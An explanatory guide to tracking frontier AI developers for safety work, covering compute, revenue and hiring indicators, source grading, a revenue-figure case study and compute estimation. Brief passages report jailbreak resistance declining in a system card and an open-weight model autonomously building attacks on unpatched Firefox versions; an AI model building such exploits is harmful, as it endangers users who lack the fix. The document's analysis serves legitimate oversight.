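# Tracking competition among AI developers and using the results in safety work

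## What tracking AI developers involves and why safety work uses it

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they publish only part of what they know about them. Tracking these companies means collecting public information and estimating the rest. The result, called a competitive landscape analysis, compares developers' capabilities, resources and safeguards at a stated date.

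Businesses track their rivals to make money. Safety researchers and governments track AI developers because the danger of a capability depends partly on who has it, how soon others will have it, and how carefully each of them handles it. A model that can break into well-defended computer networks poses a different problem when a single company keeps it under watch than when anyone can download an equivalent. Outsiders can seldom see these things directly, so they rely on indicators, which are observable quantities (such as power figures, test scores, or counts of job advertisements) that provide evidence about what they can't see.

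### The companies and what they compete over

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on the industry, covers five in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, the part of Google behind Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that makes Grok. Chinese companies such as Z.ai trail these five and are much smaller businesses. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

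Commentators disagree about which of the five developers leads. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI* of 26 November, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, used the same phrase for Anthropic and Google. Neither ranking is simply wrong, because they use different criteria. Parekh compared current scores, revenue and valuations. Pejic, who writes about investment, asked which developers could keep paying for chips and data centres, and he thought it had become harder for OpenAI to raise money on public markets.

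The most visible competition is over models. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, an article in a Hindi daily, counted twelve new ones from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November 2026, and 44 for the year. The companies also compete for customers on price. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* describes discounts that OpenAI offered to undercut Anthropic. Chips limit how many customers a company can serve. Anthropic ran short in the third quarter and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at well above its usual price. The companies also compete for staff, who carry knowledge with them when they leave. A group from OpenAI founded Anthropic. All of this requires capital, and Pejic puts the money Anthropic raised from its stock market debut and a private placement at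 $107 billion.

AI companies often buy from their competitors. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit, both of which train models that compete with Claude. Shivam's *AI in 2026* describes similar overlaps elsewhere in the industry: Google sells its own chips to nearly a hundred outside customers, and Nvidia, the main chip supplier, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models. A table with one row per company doesn't show these ties, which matter for judging which company could slow another down.

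### The terms a reader needs

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input such as a question into an output. Training adjusts the weights, first on enormous amounts of text and other data and then on practice tasks, until the outputs improve. Most frontier developers keep the file of finished weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file and run it, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded copies.

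Compute, in the AI industry, means computing power. Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. They measure a company's whole stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. A company's compute can therefore double because it plans to train a much larger model or because demand for its last one was high.

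A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction. Test questions also leak into training data. Partly for such reasons, analysts like to combine many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

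A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, reports the model's tests and safeguards and gives the developer's account of how it applied the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on the model's use inside the company, on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and on safeguards. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the card's main conclusions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI placed the stronger version, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and at "High" for AI self-improvement, a level none of its previously released models had reached.

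### Four groups of indicators

Most of what trackers record concerns resources, capabilities, timing or conduct.

The resources tracked are money, chips and staff. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Figures like this give early warning because a developer has to secure chips before it can use them, and Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Resource measures can also become less informative over time. Headcount was once a fair guide to how much work a company could do, but Anthropic researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) were working six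 hours for every hour an employee worked. Two companies with the same number of staff may now have very different capacities for research.

Capabilities are what the models can do, as shown by their scores and products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call the jump notable because it is above the recent trend, but add that one score is only one data point.

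Timing covers releases, delays and the intervals between them. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Training and testing a model takes far longer than that, so the short gap does not show that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. We also cannot tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI hurried the last steps.

Conduct covers the safeguards a developer applies and the incidents in which they fail. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI disclosed that its models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (inputs designed to get a model past its restrictions) and that it had responded by changing what the models refuse. Evidence about conduct comes mostly from the developer itself. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer that looks for a weakness and reports it can appear worse than one that never looked. Thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting plainly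 but doubts that its precautions around self-improvement would be enough when it mattered most.

Conduct is also the group that business coverage most easily leaves out. Parekh's scoreboard opens with a graphic that compares Anthropic and OpenAI on model score, revenue, valuation, compute commitments and price, but not on safeguards.

### Who keeps track, and for whom

Independent institutes do much of the public tracking of AI developers. Epoch AI set up its company database to help researchers, policymakers and the public understand the industry's growth (*Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub*, 2025). The database, *AI companies*, covers revenue, funding, staff, compute spending and usage. It relies on public reports rather than commercial databases so that anyone can use it for free and check where a number came from. As a result, it omits Alibaba, about which too little is public. Where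 companies disclose little, researchers look for indirect evidence. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, for example, Ho (2026) inferred Chinese developers' strategies from the people they were trying to hire.

Government institutes focus on what models can do and how they behave. Sarma and colleagues list the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the outside bodies that evaluate companies' models, along with private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Some of these testers work with the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Alignment tests check, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

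Developers also watch one another for pricing and product planning, and in some cases because their own risk policies refer to what rivals have released. They hold evidence that nobody else has. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of sudden gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the companies are best placed to measure this. But they expect individual companies to hesitate for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity.

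Investors track developers to decide what a stake in them is worth, and some publish what they find. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is the ninth edition of an annual survey by an investor who has backed AI companies since 2013. Each year he makes predictions and later grades them. It helps to know what a financial forecaster stands to gain. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, projected revenue of $636 billion for the company in 2030, according to Mint, while William Blair, a bank with no part in the sale, projected $414 billion.

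Journalists obtain documents and insiders' accounts that companies did not mean to publish, and much of what the institutes record starts with this reporting. So two trackers may agree only because they read the same article.

### One figure, two questions

In autumn 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres. The disclosure was meant for investors, but the figure is equally useful to people who study risk.

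Investors look at the commitments to judge whether Anthropic can pay and what will be left over. The commitments came to nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments of $132 billion, and Jay Goldberg, a Seaport Research Partners analyst cited by Hindustan Times, thought the company's profitability might be temporary. Safety analysts want to know how much compute the money will buy, by when, and what Anthropic could train with it. They can compare the roughly $70 billion due within twelve months with Anthropic's current spending on compute, which is close to $40 billion a year based on its latest quarter. The difference points to continued fast growth, though some of the new chips will only serve customers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's finances with this sort of question in mind and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate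 obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

Investors and safety analysts can interpret the same spending differently. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that investors admired Anthropic's spending discipline and had cooled on OpenAI, which was buying compute aggressively. By late November, Anthropic's commitments exceeded OpenAI's $750 billion, according to Parekh's figures. Shareholders may see this as a loss of discipline, while a safety analyst would conclude that a second developer is preparing to train and run models on a vast scale, whether or not its shareholders do well.

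### From an observation to a decision

Any use of tracking in safety work relies on a series of steps, from an observation to an estimate, a comparison, a judgement about risk, and finally a decision. Epoch AI's work on hacking skills in late 2026 covers most of these steps.

Epoch used results on cybersecurity benchmarks to estimate a single score for the cyber capability of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. It then compared that score with those of earlier closed models and found that the best of them had reached the same level six to seven months before. This suggests that a hacking ability that a leading company restricts today may be free to download in about half a year.

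Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment that gives the judgement some support. When a software maker publishes a security fix, attackers can study it and target users who have not yet received it. GLM-5.3, working without human input in an offline test environment, built such attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Other people decide how to respond. A browser maker might shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, or a government might press closed developers to give defenders early access to their best models.

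Each step in this reasoning can fail. If the benchmark questions had leaked into GLM-5.3's training data, its results would partly reflect memorisation. The estimate combines many tests into one number, although a model can be good at finding flaws in software and poor at the rest of an attack. The comparison leaves out models that closed developers use internally but have not released, so the gap between the best existing model and the best downloadable one could be wider than seven months. The next open-weight release could also narrow it. The judgement draws on a result from only one program, Firefox. The same researchers could not repeat that result with Google's Chrome, although they suspect that better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

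Uncertainty is also often lost when people repeat estimates. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI's compute slightly above Google DeepMind's, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents against 1.58 million. But the 90 percent range for DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million, and OpenAI's whole range fits inside it. Repeating only the medians makes a near-tie look like a lead, and a policymaker who hears only that OpenAI is ahead can't tell how close the estimates are.

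Even a sound judgement does not settle the decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance also does little to help someone choose an action, unless someone has worked out whether that action would change the chance. They propose deciding in advance which observations should prompt a rethink. For example, if AI systems became able to complete software projects of several weeks on their own, planners who had assumed slow progress would have to revise their plans.

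## Choosing what to record and grading the sources

A planner who has decided in advance which observations would change the plan already has most of a list of what to record. It is tempting to work the other way round, collecting whatever companies make easy to get (valuations, user counts) and looking for a use afterwards. A safer procedure starts from the risk:

1. Write the question down precisely enough to have an answer. "How far ahead is the leader?" is too loose. "By what month could anyone download a model that hacks as well as today's best?" will do.
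2. Pick indicators whose value could change that answer. A new open-weight model's score on hacking tests could. Anthropic's share price could not.
3. Fix the definitions before looking at the numbers: what counts, over what period, and for which part of the company.
4. Enter each value with the date it describes, the date of publication, the source and a range. If the source gives no range, leave the field empty.
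5. When a better figure arrives, add it and mark the old one as superseded, but don't delete it. People may have made decisions on the old figure, and the corrections show over time which sources to trust.

With one indicator per question, a record for late November 2026 might look like this:

| Question | Indicator | Value and date | Source | Range or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress? | Highest ECI score of any released model | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2), November 2026; previous record 169 | Bogaart and colleagues, outside estimate | One score, above the earlier trend |
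| How close are rivals? | Time by which the best open-weight model trails closed ones on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3), October 2026 | Epoch AI, outside estimate | Released models only |
| Are safeguards keeping up? | Whether a developer's new model resists jailbreaks better or worse than its last | Worse (GPT-6.2), November 2026 | OpenAI's system card, company statement | Direction only; the developer reports on itself |

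A software maker counting on six months of warning would need a new plan if the cyber lag fell from six months to two. A rise to seven would change little, so there is little point in arguing over a one-month difference.

### How Epoch AI keeps its company database

Epoch AI's database of AI companies is a public example of such a record. Epoch AI has no formal selection criteria, but it includes companies for which training their own models is a core business and gives priority to those near the frontier or with the largest sales. The database began in September 2025 with seven companies and 30 revenue reports, and now holds eleven companies and 74 reports.

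Each report has separate fields for the date a figure describes and the date someone published it. It also has room for three sources and a note with quotations and reasoning. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) defines three grades of confidence. "Confident" means a primary or official source with specific figures. "Likely" means a credible secondary source, such as a news report based on insiders. "Uncertain" covers less credible sources and doubtful claims.

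These grades describe where a number came from. The revenue fields include no numerical range, so users have to guess how far off a number might be. Only 17 of the 74 revenue reports link to a second source. Epoch AI warns users against treating any single data point as completely reliable, because companies sometimes make false claims and their accounting practices differ.

### What each kind of source is worth

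Audited accounts deserve the most trust, because an outside accountant has examined them and the company risks legal penalties for lying. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the US market regulator. US rules require audited annual accounts in an S-1 but allow unaudited figures for the months since. So the annual revenue reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* ($41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025) is more reliable than the $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy.

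An accurate figure can still mislead. Anyone asking whether lack of money will soon slow Anthropic down needs its operating loss for the first half of 2026, which was $693 million, rather than its net loss, which was $80.7 billion. An accounting charge made up $72.4 billion of the net loss. Investors held notes they could swap for shares, and as Anthropic's valuation rose, the company had to record the notes' higher value as a loss.

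A prospectus is meant to sell shares and to protect the company from lawsuits, and both purposes affect what it contains. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages, the first of them about models that behave in unintended ways. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic downplays both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A long list of risks gives legal protection whether or not the company means to act on any of them, so it's weak evidence about conduct. Specific disclosures are more useful, because they can include facts that few companies would put in a press release. For example, Anthropic estimates that customers who were breaking its terms of service provided 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue.

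A company's statements outside a filing are good sources for facts it controls, such as prices and release dates, but the company chooses what to disclose. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that before the filing, Anthropic had published run rates and nothing else about its income, not even quarterly revenue. According to Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO*, companies and their bankers commonly release such figures before a listing to anchor investors' expectations. AllMind and Newsquawk are minor sources, but the incentive they describe is obvious.

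A named executive has a reputation to lose and may have to answer follow-up questions. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. That December, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the two companies hadn't yet completed a definitive agreement, and Epoch AI now describes the deal as probably cancelled or on hold. Because executives also want to promote their companies, an admission like Kress's deserves more weight than a claim that makes the company look good.

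Anthropic's filing provided a rare chance to check press reports based on unnamed sources. Before the filing became public, Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* repeated 2025 figures that Reuters had taken from a leaked prospectus: revenue of $4.6 billion and a net loss of $42 billion. Both match the filing after rounding. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, and the filed figure was about 6 percent higher, at $11.56 billion. This is a good result for leaked documents, but it comes from a single company. Leakers also choose what to release, so even accurate figures can give too favorable a picture.

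Outside estimates usually rank last, partly because it is hard to tell whether they are independent. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* cites the research firm Sacra's figure of $25 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue in February 2026. The Information had already reported that number from an unnamed source, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. The figures may therefore be a single piece of evidence.

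An estimate is more useful when its author shows the arithmetic. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published by Where's Your Ed At, starts from leaked figures for OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. The payment for the first quarter of 2024 was $77.3 million. If Microsoft's share was a fifth, OpenAI's revenue that quarter was at least $386.5 million. A reader who doubts the leak or the one-fifth share can see how the revenue estimate depends on it.

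### Which developers have published accounts

By December 2026, OpenAI was the only one of the five leading US developers without public accounts, either its own or a parent's. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have published audited accounts for years. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Anthropic followed on 19 November. A US listing requires audited accounts. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but has put it off until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

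Anthropic's accounts are the most useful of these for tracking AI, because AI is its whole business. Alphabet's accounts also cover search advertising, and SpaceX's also cover rockets, so readers can learn little about their AI units from the group totals. Some Chinese developers publish financial reports too. Ho used them to check inferences about strategy drawn from job advertisements. The reports showed that 73 percent of MiniMax's 2025 revenue came from international markets, compared with 9.8 percent of Z.ai's.

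If a company doesn't publish its accounts, its investors' accounts can help. While Anthropic was still private, Amazon reported in a quarterly filing that it had raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion to reflect the price in recent funding rounds. Someone tracking OpenAI can look for similar entries in the accounts of its listed shareholders.

### OpenAI's apparent jump in revenue

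Fast-growing companies like to report a run rate, also called annualized revenue, which multiplies a recent month or quarter up to a year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it has never earned that much in a year. Annual recurring revenue leaves out one-off income. The $10 billion that OpenAI announced in June 2025 excluded Microsoft's licence payments and large one-time deals, according to a spokesperson quoted in Willison's *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*. OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2025 was about $4.3 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI revenue hits $4.3 billion in first half of 2025, report says* (2025). The two figures are compatible because a run rate reflects the latest month, while a half-year total includes the slower months before it.

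On 13 August 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, and Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* repeated the figure. On 29 September, Axios put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Treating the two figures as one series gives growth of up to 75 percent in 47 days. Growth of 75 percent every 47 days would multiply revenue by about 77 in a year.

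A tracker should have doubted the September figure at once, because if it belonged to the same series as the earlier ones, OpenAI's revenue was suddenly growing at a rate of 77-fold a year. Between late March and mid-August, OpenAI's reported run rate had risen from about $24 billion to $40 billion, a pace of roughly fourfold a year. Anthropic, which was growing unusually fast, increased its revenue by 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, or between four- and fivefold a year. The label had also changed from "annualized" to "annual recurring," and the figures came from different outlets. The journalists had probably received numbers calculated in different ways, which is much more common than such fast growth at a company of this size.

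The explanation came on 8 October, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of September. According to Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026), investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, and this produced the $40 billion in August. OpenAI then told investors that it had grown by more than 70 percent, and people applied this growth to the adjusted figure. Adding 70 percent to $40 billion gives $68 billion, the number CNBC had reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

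OpenAI's quarterly revenue fits this account. If the $50 billion already includes the 70 percent growth, the starting point was about $29 billion. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, a yearly rate of $26.8 billion.

The Financial Times' source attributed the adjustment to investors, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI itself indicated nearly $70 billion at an investor event. OpenAI did not comment, and Reuters could not verify the first report of the correction, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*. Epoch AI grades its $50 billion entry "Likely" and keeps the $70 billion figure in the note, with the reason for replacing it. Even this careful record seems to contain an error, since it dates the report 8 September,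 three weeks before the end of the period the figure describes.

Kept according to the procedure, OpenAI's record for 2026 would look like this:

| Date | Annualized revenue | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February | $25 billion | The Information, via RTÉ | Current |
| Late March | About $24 billion ($2 billion a month) | OpenAI, via Webull | Current, rounded |
| Published 13 August | Above $40 billion | Bloomberg, via Webull | Adjusted by investors; not comparable |
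| Published 29 September | Near $70 billion | Axios, via Epoch AI | Superseded 8 October |
| End of September | Near $50 billion | Financial Times, via Exame | Current |

Only the rows marked current belong in a growth calculation. OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled from February to September, a rate of a little over threefold a year. The dip in March is probably due to rounding.

The correction also changed the ranking. OpenAI appeared to have passed Anthropic, whose run rate was above $65 billion in July, until OpenAI's figure was corrected from $70 billion to $50 billion. Anthropic's figure also depends on how sales through cloud partners are counted. Reuters calculated that these sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue last year and that the partners kept about 16 percent of them. If those proportions still hold, subtracting the partners' share lowers Anthropic's $65 billion by 8 percent,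 to about $60 billion. Excluding partner sales altogether lowers it to about $33 billion, which would put OpenAI ahead again. The 8 percent correction is fairer because Epoch AI's note describes the disputed adjustment as adding money that partners had not shared with OpenAI.

### Job postings and staff counts

Accounts describe the past, so to learn what a company plans to do, Epoch AI also keeps *Frontier Lab Hiring*, a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. Companies remove old postings, but with saved copies a tracker can still see when a type of role first appeared and how long a listing stayed up.

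Job postings are informative because a company can't recruit a specialist without describing the work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the open roles at four US developers in March. OpenAI had 21 roles for designing its own chips and 15 for a consumer device. The descriptions suggested that the device was portable and had a camera. Anthropic had no chip-design roles. Over the previous year, sales and related work had grown from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's.

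They also found that research made up only 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill, so a large research team with few departures would hardly appear in them. The low percentages therefore don't establish that the companies were turning away from research. Readers also can't tell from a single advertisement whether the company will hire one person, ten or nobody.

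The same limits apply to other quantities. Ho and his co-authors found a ByteDance posting that required experience with Nvidia's software, which is good evidence that ByteDance runs models on Nvidia chips, but they could not tell from it how many chips the company had. Their comparison of experience requirements also depends on how they treat postings that don't specify a number of years. US developers asked for 5.5 years on average and Chinese developers for 1.6, but the Chinese average rises to 3.4 when those postings are excluded.

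Job postings for safety roles need particular care as sources, partly because companies know that outsiders read their careers pages. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic's recruitment of people to prevent catastrophic misuse. A company spokesperson said that the job titles name the exact harm to attract the right candidates. Such postings are evidence that Anthropic is prepared to pay for this work, at salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s, but not that the resulting safeguards are effective.

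Staff counts also depend on definitions. You and colleagues distinguish between a whole company, its AI division, a single role and contractors. Epoch AI uses the AI division for Google, so its Google count can leave out support staff whose counterparts at OpenAI are included. Companies also differ in what they outsource. Even a count from an official form can be misread. Epoch AI's database dates its figure of 52 for OpenAI to 31 December 2016, but the figure comes from a tax return, which counts everyone employed at some point in the year.

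AI agents complicate both measures. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as the use of agents spread. A fall in junior postings may therefore mean that a company is automating work, whereas a few years ago it would naturally have suggested a slowdown.

### Legal limits on collecting information

Most of the methods above rely on material that companies or journalists have already published. The legal risk rises when a tracker tries to get information that a company is trying to keep private. The law varies by country, and anyone planning to do this needs a lawyer.

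Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because others don't know it. A developer's unpublished training methods could easily qualify. Improper ways of getting a trade secret include theft, bribery, deception and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. Working it out independently, or by studying a lawfully acquired product, is not improper. An analyst may therefore estimate a model's size from its speed and price, but should not ask one of the developer's engineers for it.

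Employees, contractors and outside testers often sign confidentiality agreements that can still bind them after they leave. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover sending the same information to a research institute. Now that Anthropic is listed, a tracker who trades on inside information about the company could also break securities law.

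Terms of use can restrict automated collection and model testing. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, a US appeals court doubted in 2022 that collecting public web pages violated the federal hacking law, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Anyone who saves public job postings to track developers should therefore read the site's terms as well as the law. Researchers who pay for access to a model to test it should also read the developer's terms, because the developer can close their account.

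## Estimating a developer's computing power

An outsider can estimate a developer's computing power without using trade secrets. Chip sellers report their revenue, data centres need permits and electricity, and developers that rent chips pay large bills. A tracker can make an estimate from each of these and check the estimates against one another.

Compute is worth estimating because it limits how large a model a developer can train, how many experiments its researchers can run, and how many copies of a finished model can work at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The number of copies matters more as models take over research work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises a report in which Jason Li estimates that the memory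 chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, a fivefold range that suggests how imprecise such estimates are.

### What Epoch AI counts

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI's AI Chip Users dataset, which launched on 9 September 2026 and covers the five leading US developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the dataset omits the leading Chinese developers because Epoch AI's researchers know the US industry better, not because China matters less.

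To add up different chips, the researchers take each type of chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divide it by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and multiply by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation uses eight binary digits for each number, and using fewer digits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Google's TPUv7, an AI chip the company designs for itself, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

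H100-equivalents don't account for memory or the connections between chips, which often determine how fast a model can answer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Using H100-equivalents alone to estimate how many agents a developer could run will therefore underestimate the growth.

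The dataset counts the chips a developer can use, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of theirs and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google owns a huge number, but DeepMind gets only some of them. A rented chip counts even when it sits idle. Chips that cloud companies use to offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their own customers are a borderline case. The researchers include them for Anthropic, which pays for them, and try to leave them out for OpenAI, which does not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this decision changes a developer's total by around 10 to 25 percent.

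Each estimate comes with a 90 percent interval. The researchers choose a range of plausible values for every uncertain input, such as the price of using a chip for an hour. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The published estimate is the middle result, and the interval leaves out the lowest 5 percent and the highest 5 percent of results.

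The interval reflects the researchers' uncertainty about their inputs. If they misread a disclosure or left out something important, the true figure could easily lie outside the interval. They admit that some of the ranges are guesses, and call their estimate of Meta's split between frontier AI and other uses "vibe-sy."

### Estimating from chip sales

To estimate how many chips a chipmaker sold in a quarter, a tracker can split its AI revenue for that quarter among the chip models on sale and divide each part by that model's price. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia and compares the results with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025.

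On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate for Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the average chip went from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5. A tracker who counted only chips would have missed a good part of this growth. By comparison, the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide in a quarter takes nine months to double, though Broadcom's strong quarter may partly reflect the timing of deliveries.

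Revenue is a poor shortcut for estimating computing power. Broadcom reported $16.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its third quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Dividing this by 800,000 gives almost $21,000 per chip, but that is not the price of a TPU, because Broadcom's AI revenue also includes networking equipment and other customers' chips. Those customers include OpenAI, whose first chip Broadcom had begun shipping, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's financial quarter also ends earlier than the calendar quarter.

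Even with an exact count of sales, two more steps add error. The first is installation, which takes time. The researchers assume a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, but say they have little detailed evidence for it. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months. When sales grow this fast, even a short delay makes a big difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that by the end of 2025 customers had bought chips equivalent to 20 million H100s but had the equivalent of only about 16 million running.

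The bigger problem is working out who uses the chips. For DeepMind, the calculation goes like this:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three-quarters of them TPUs.
2. About 69 percent were up and running, or 3.4 million.
3. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of Google's AI compute served its cloud business. The researchers guess that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of this half and 57 percent of the other, or 46 percent overall.
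4. This gives DeepMind about 1.6 million.

Google's total is fairly well known, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.9 million. DeepMind's share could be from 32 to 67 percent, so most of the uncertainty comes from step 3. Outside evidence doesn't settle DeepMind's share. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that about 40 percent of Google's capacity went to DeepMind's training alone. Adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers could push the share above half, which is hard to reconcile with what the finance chief said.

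The same difficulty applies to Meta, because its advertising and content recommendations also run on AI chips. Some buyers also hide where chips end up. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with smuggling. If chips were smuggled, a count based on declared buyers would put them in the wrong country.

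### Estimating from electricity

A data centre's power supply limits the number of chips it can run. Epoch AI tracks large sites with satellite images and permits, which help show how much power a site will have and when each part will be ready. To estimate the number of chips from the power supply, a tracker first subtracts the power used by cooling and other equipment, since a whole facility draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computers. The tracker then divides the rest by the power each chip needs.

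The estimate depends heavily on which chips the data center uses. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so 100 megawatts of electricity for the computers can run about 69,000 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of about 2.5 H100s. The same 100 megawatts can run about 48,000 GB200s, which count as 121,000 H100-equivalents.

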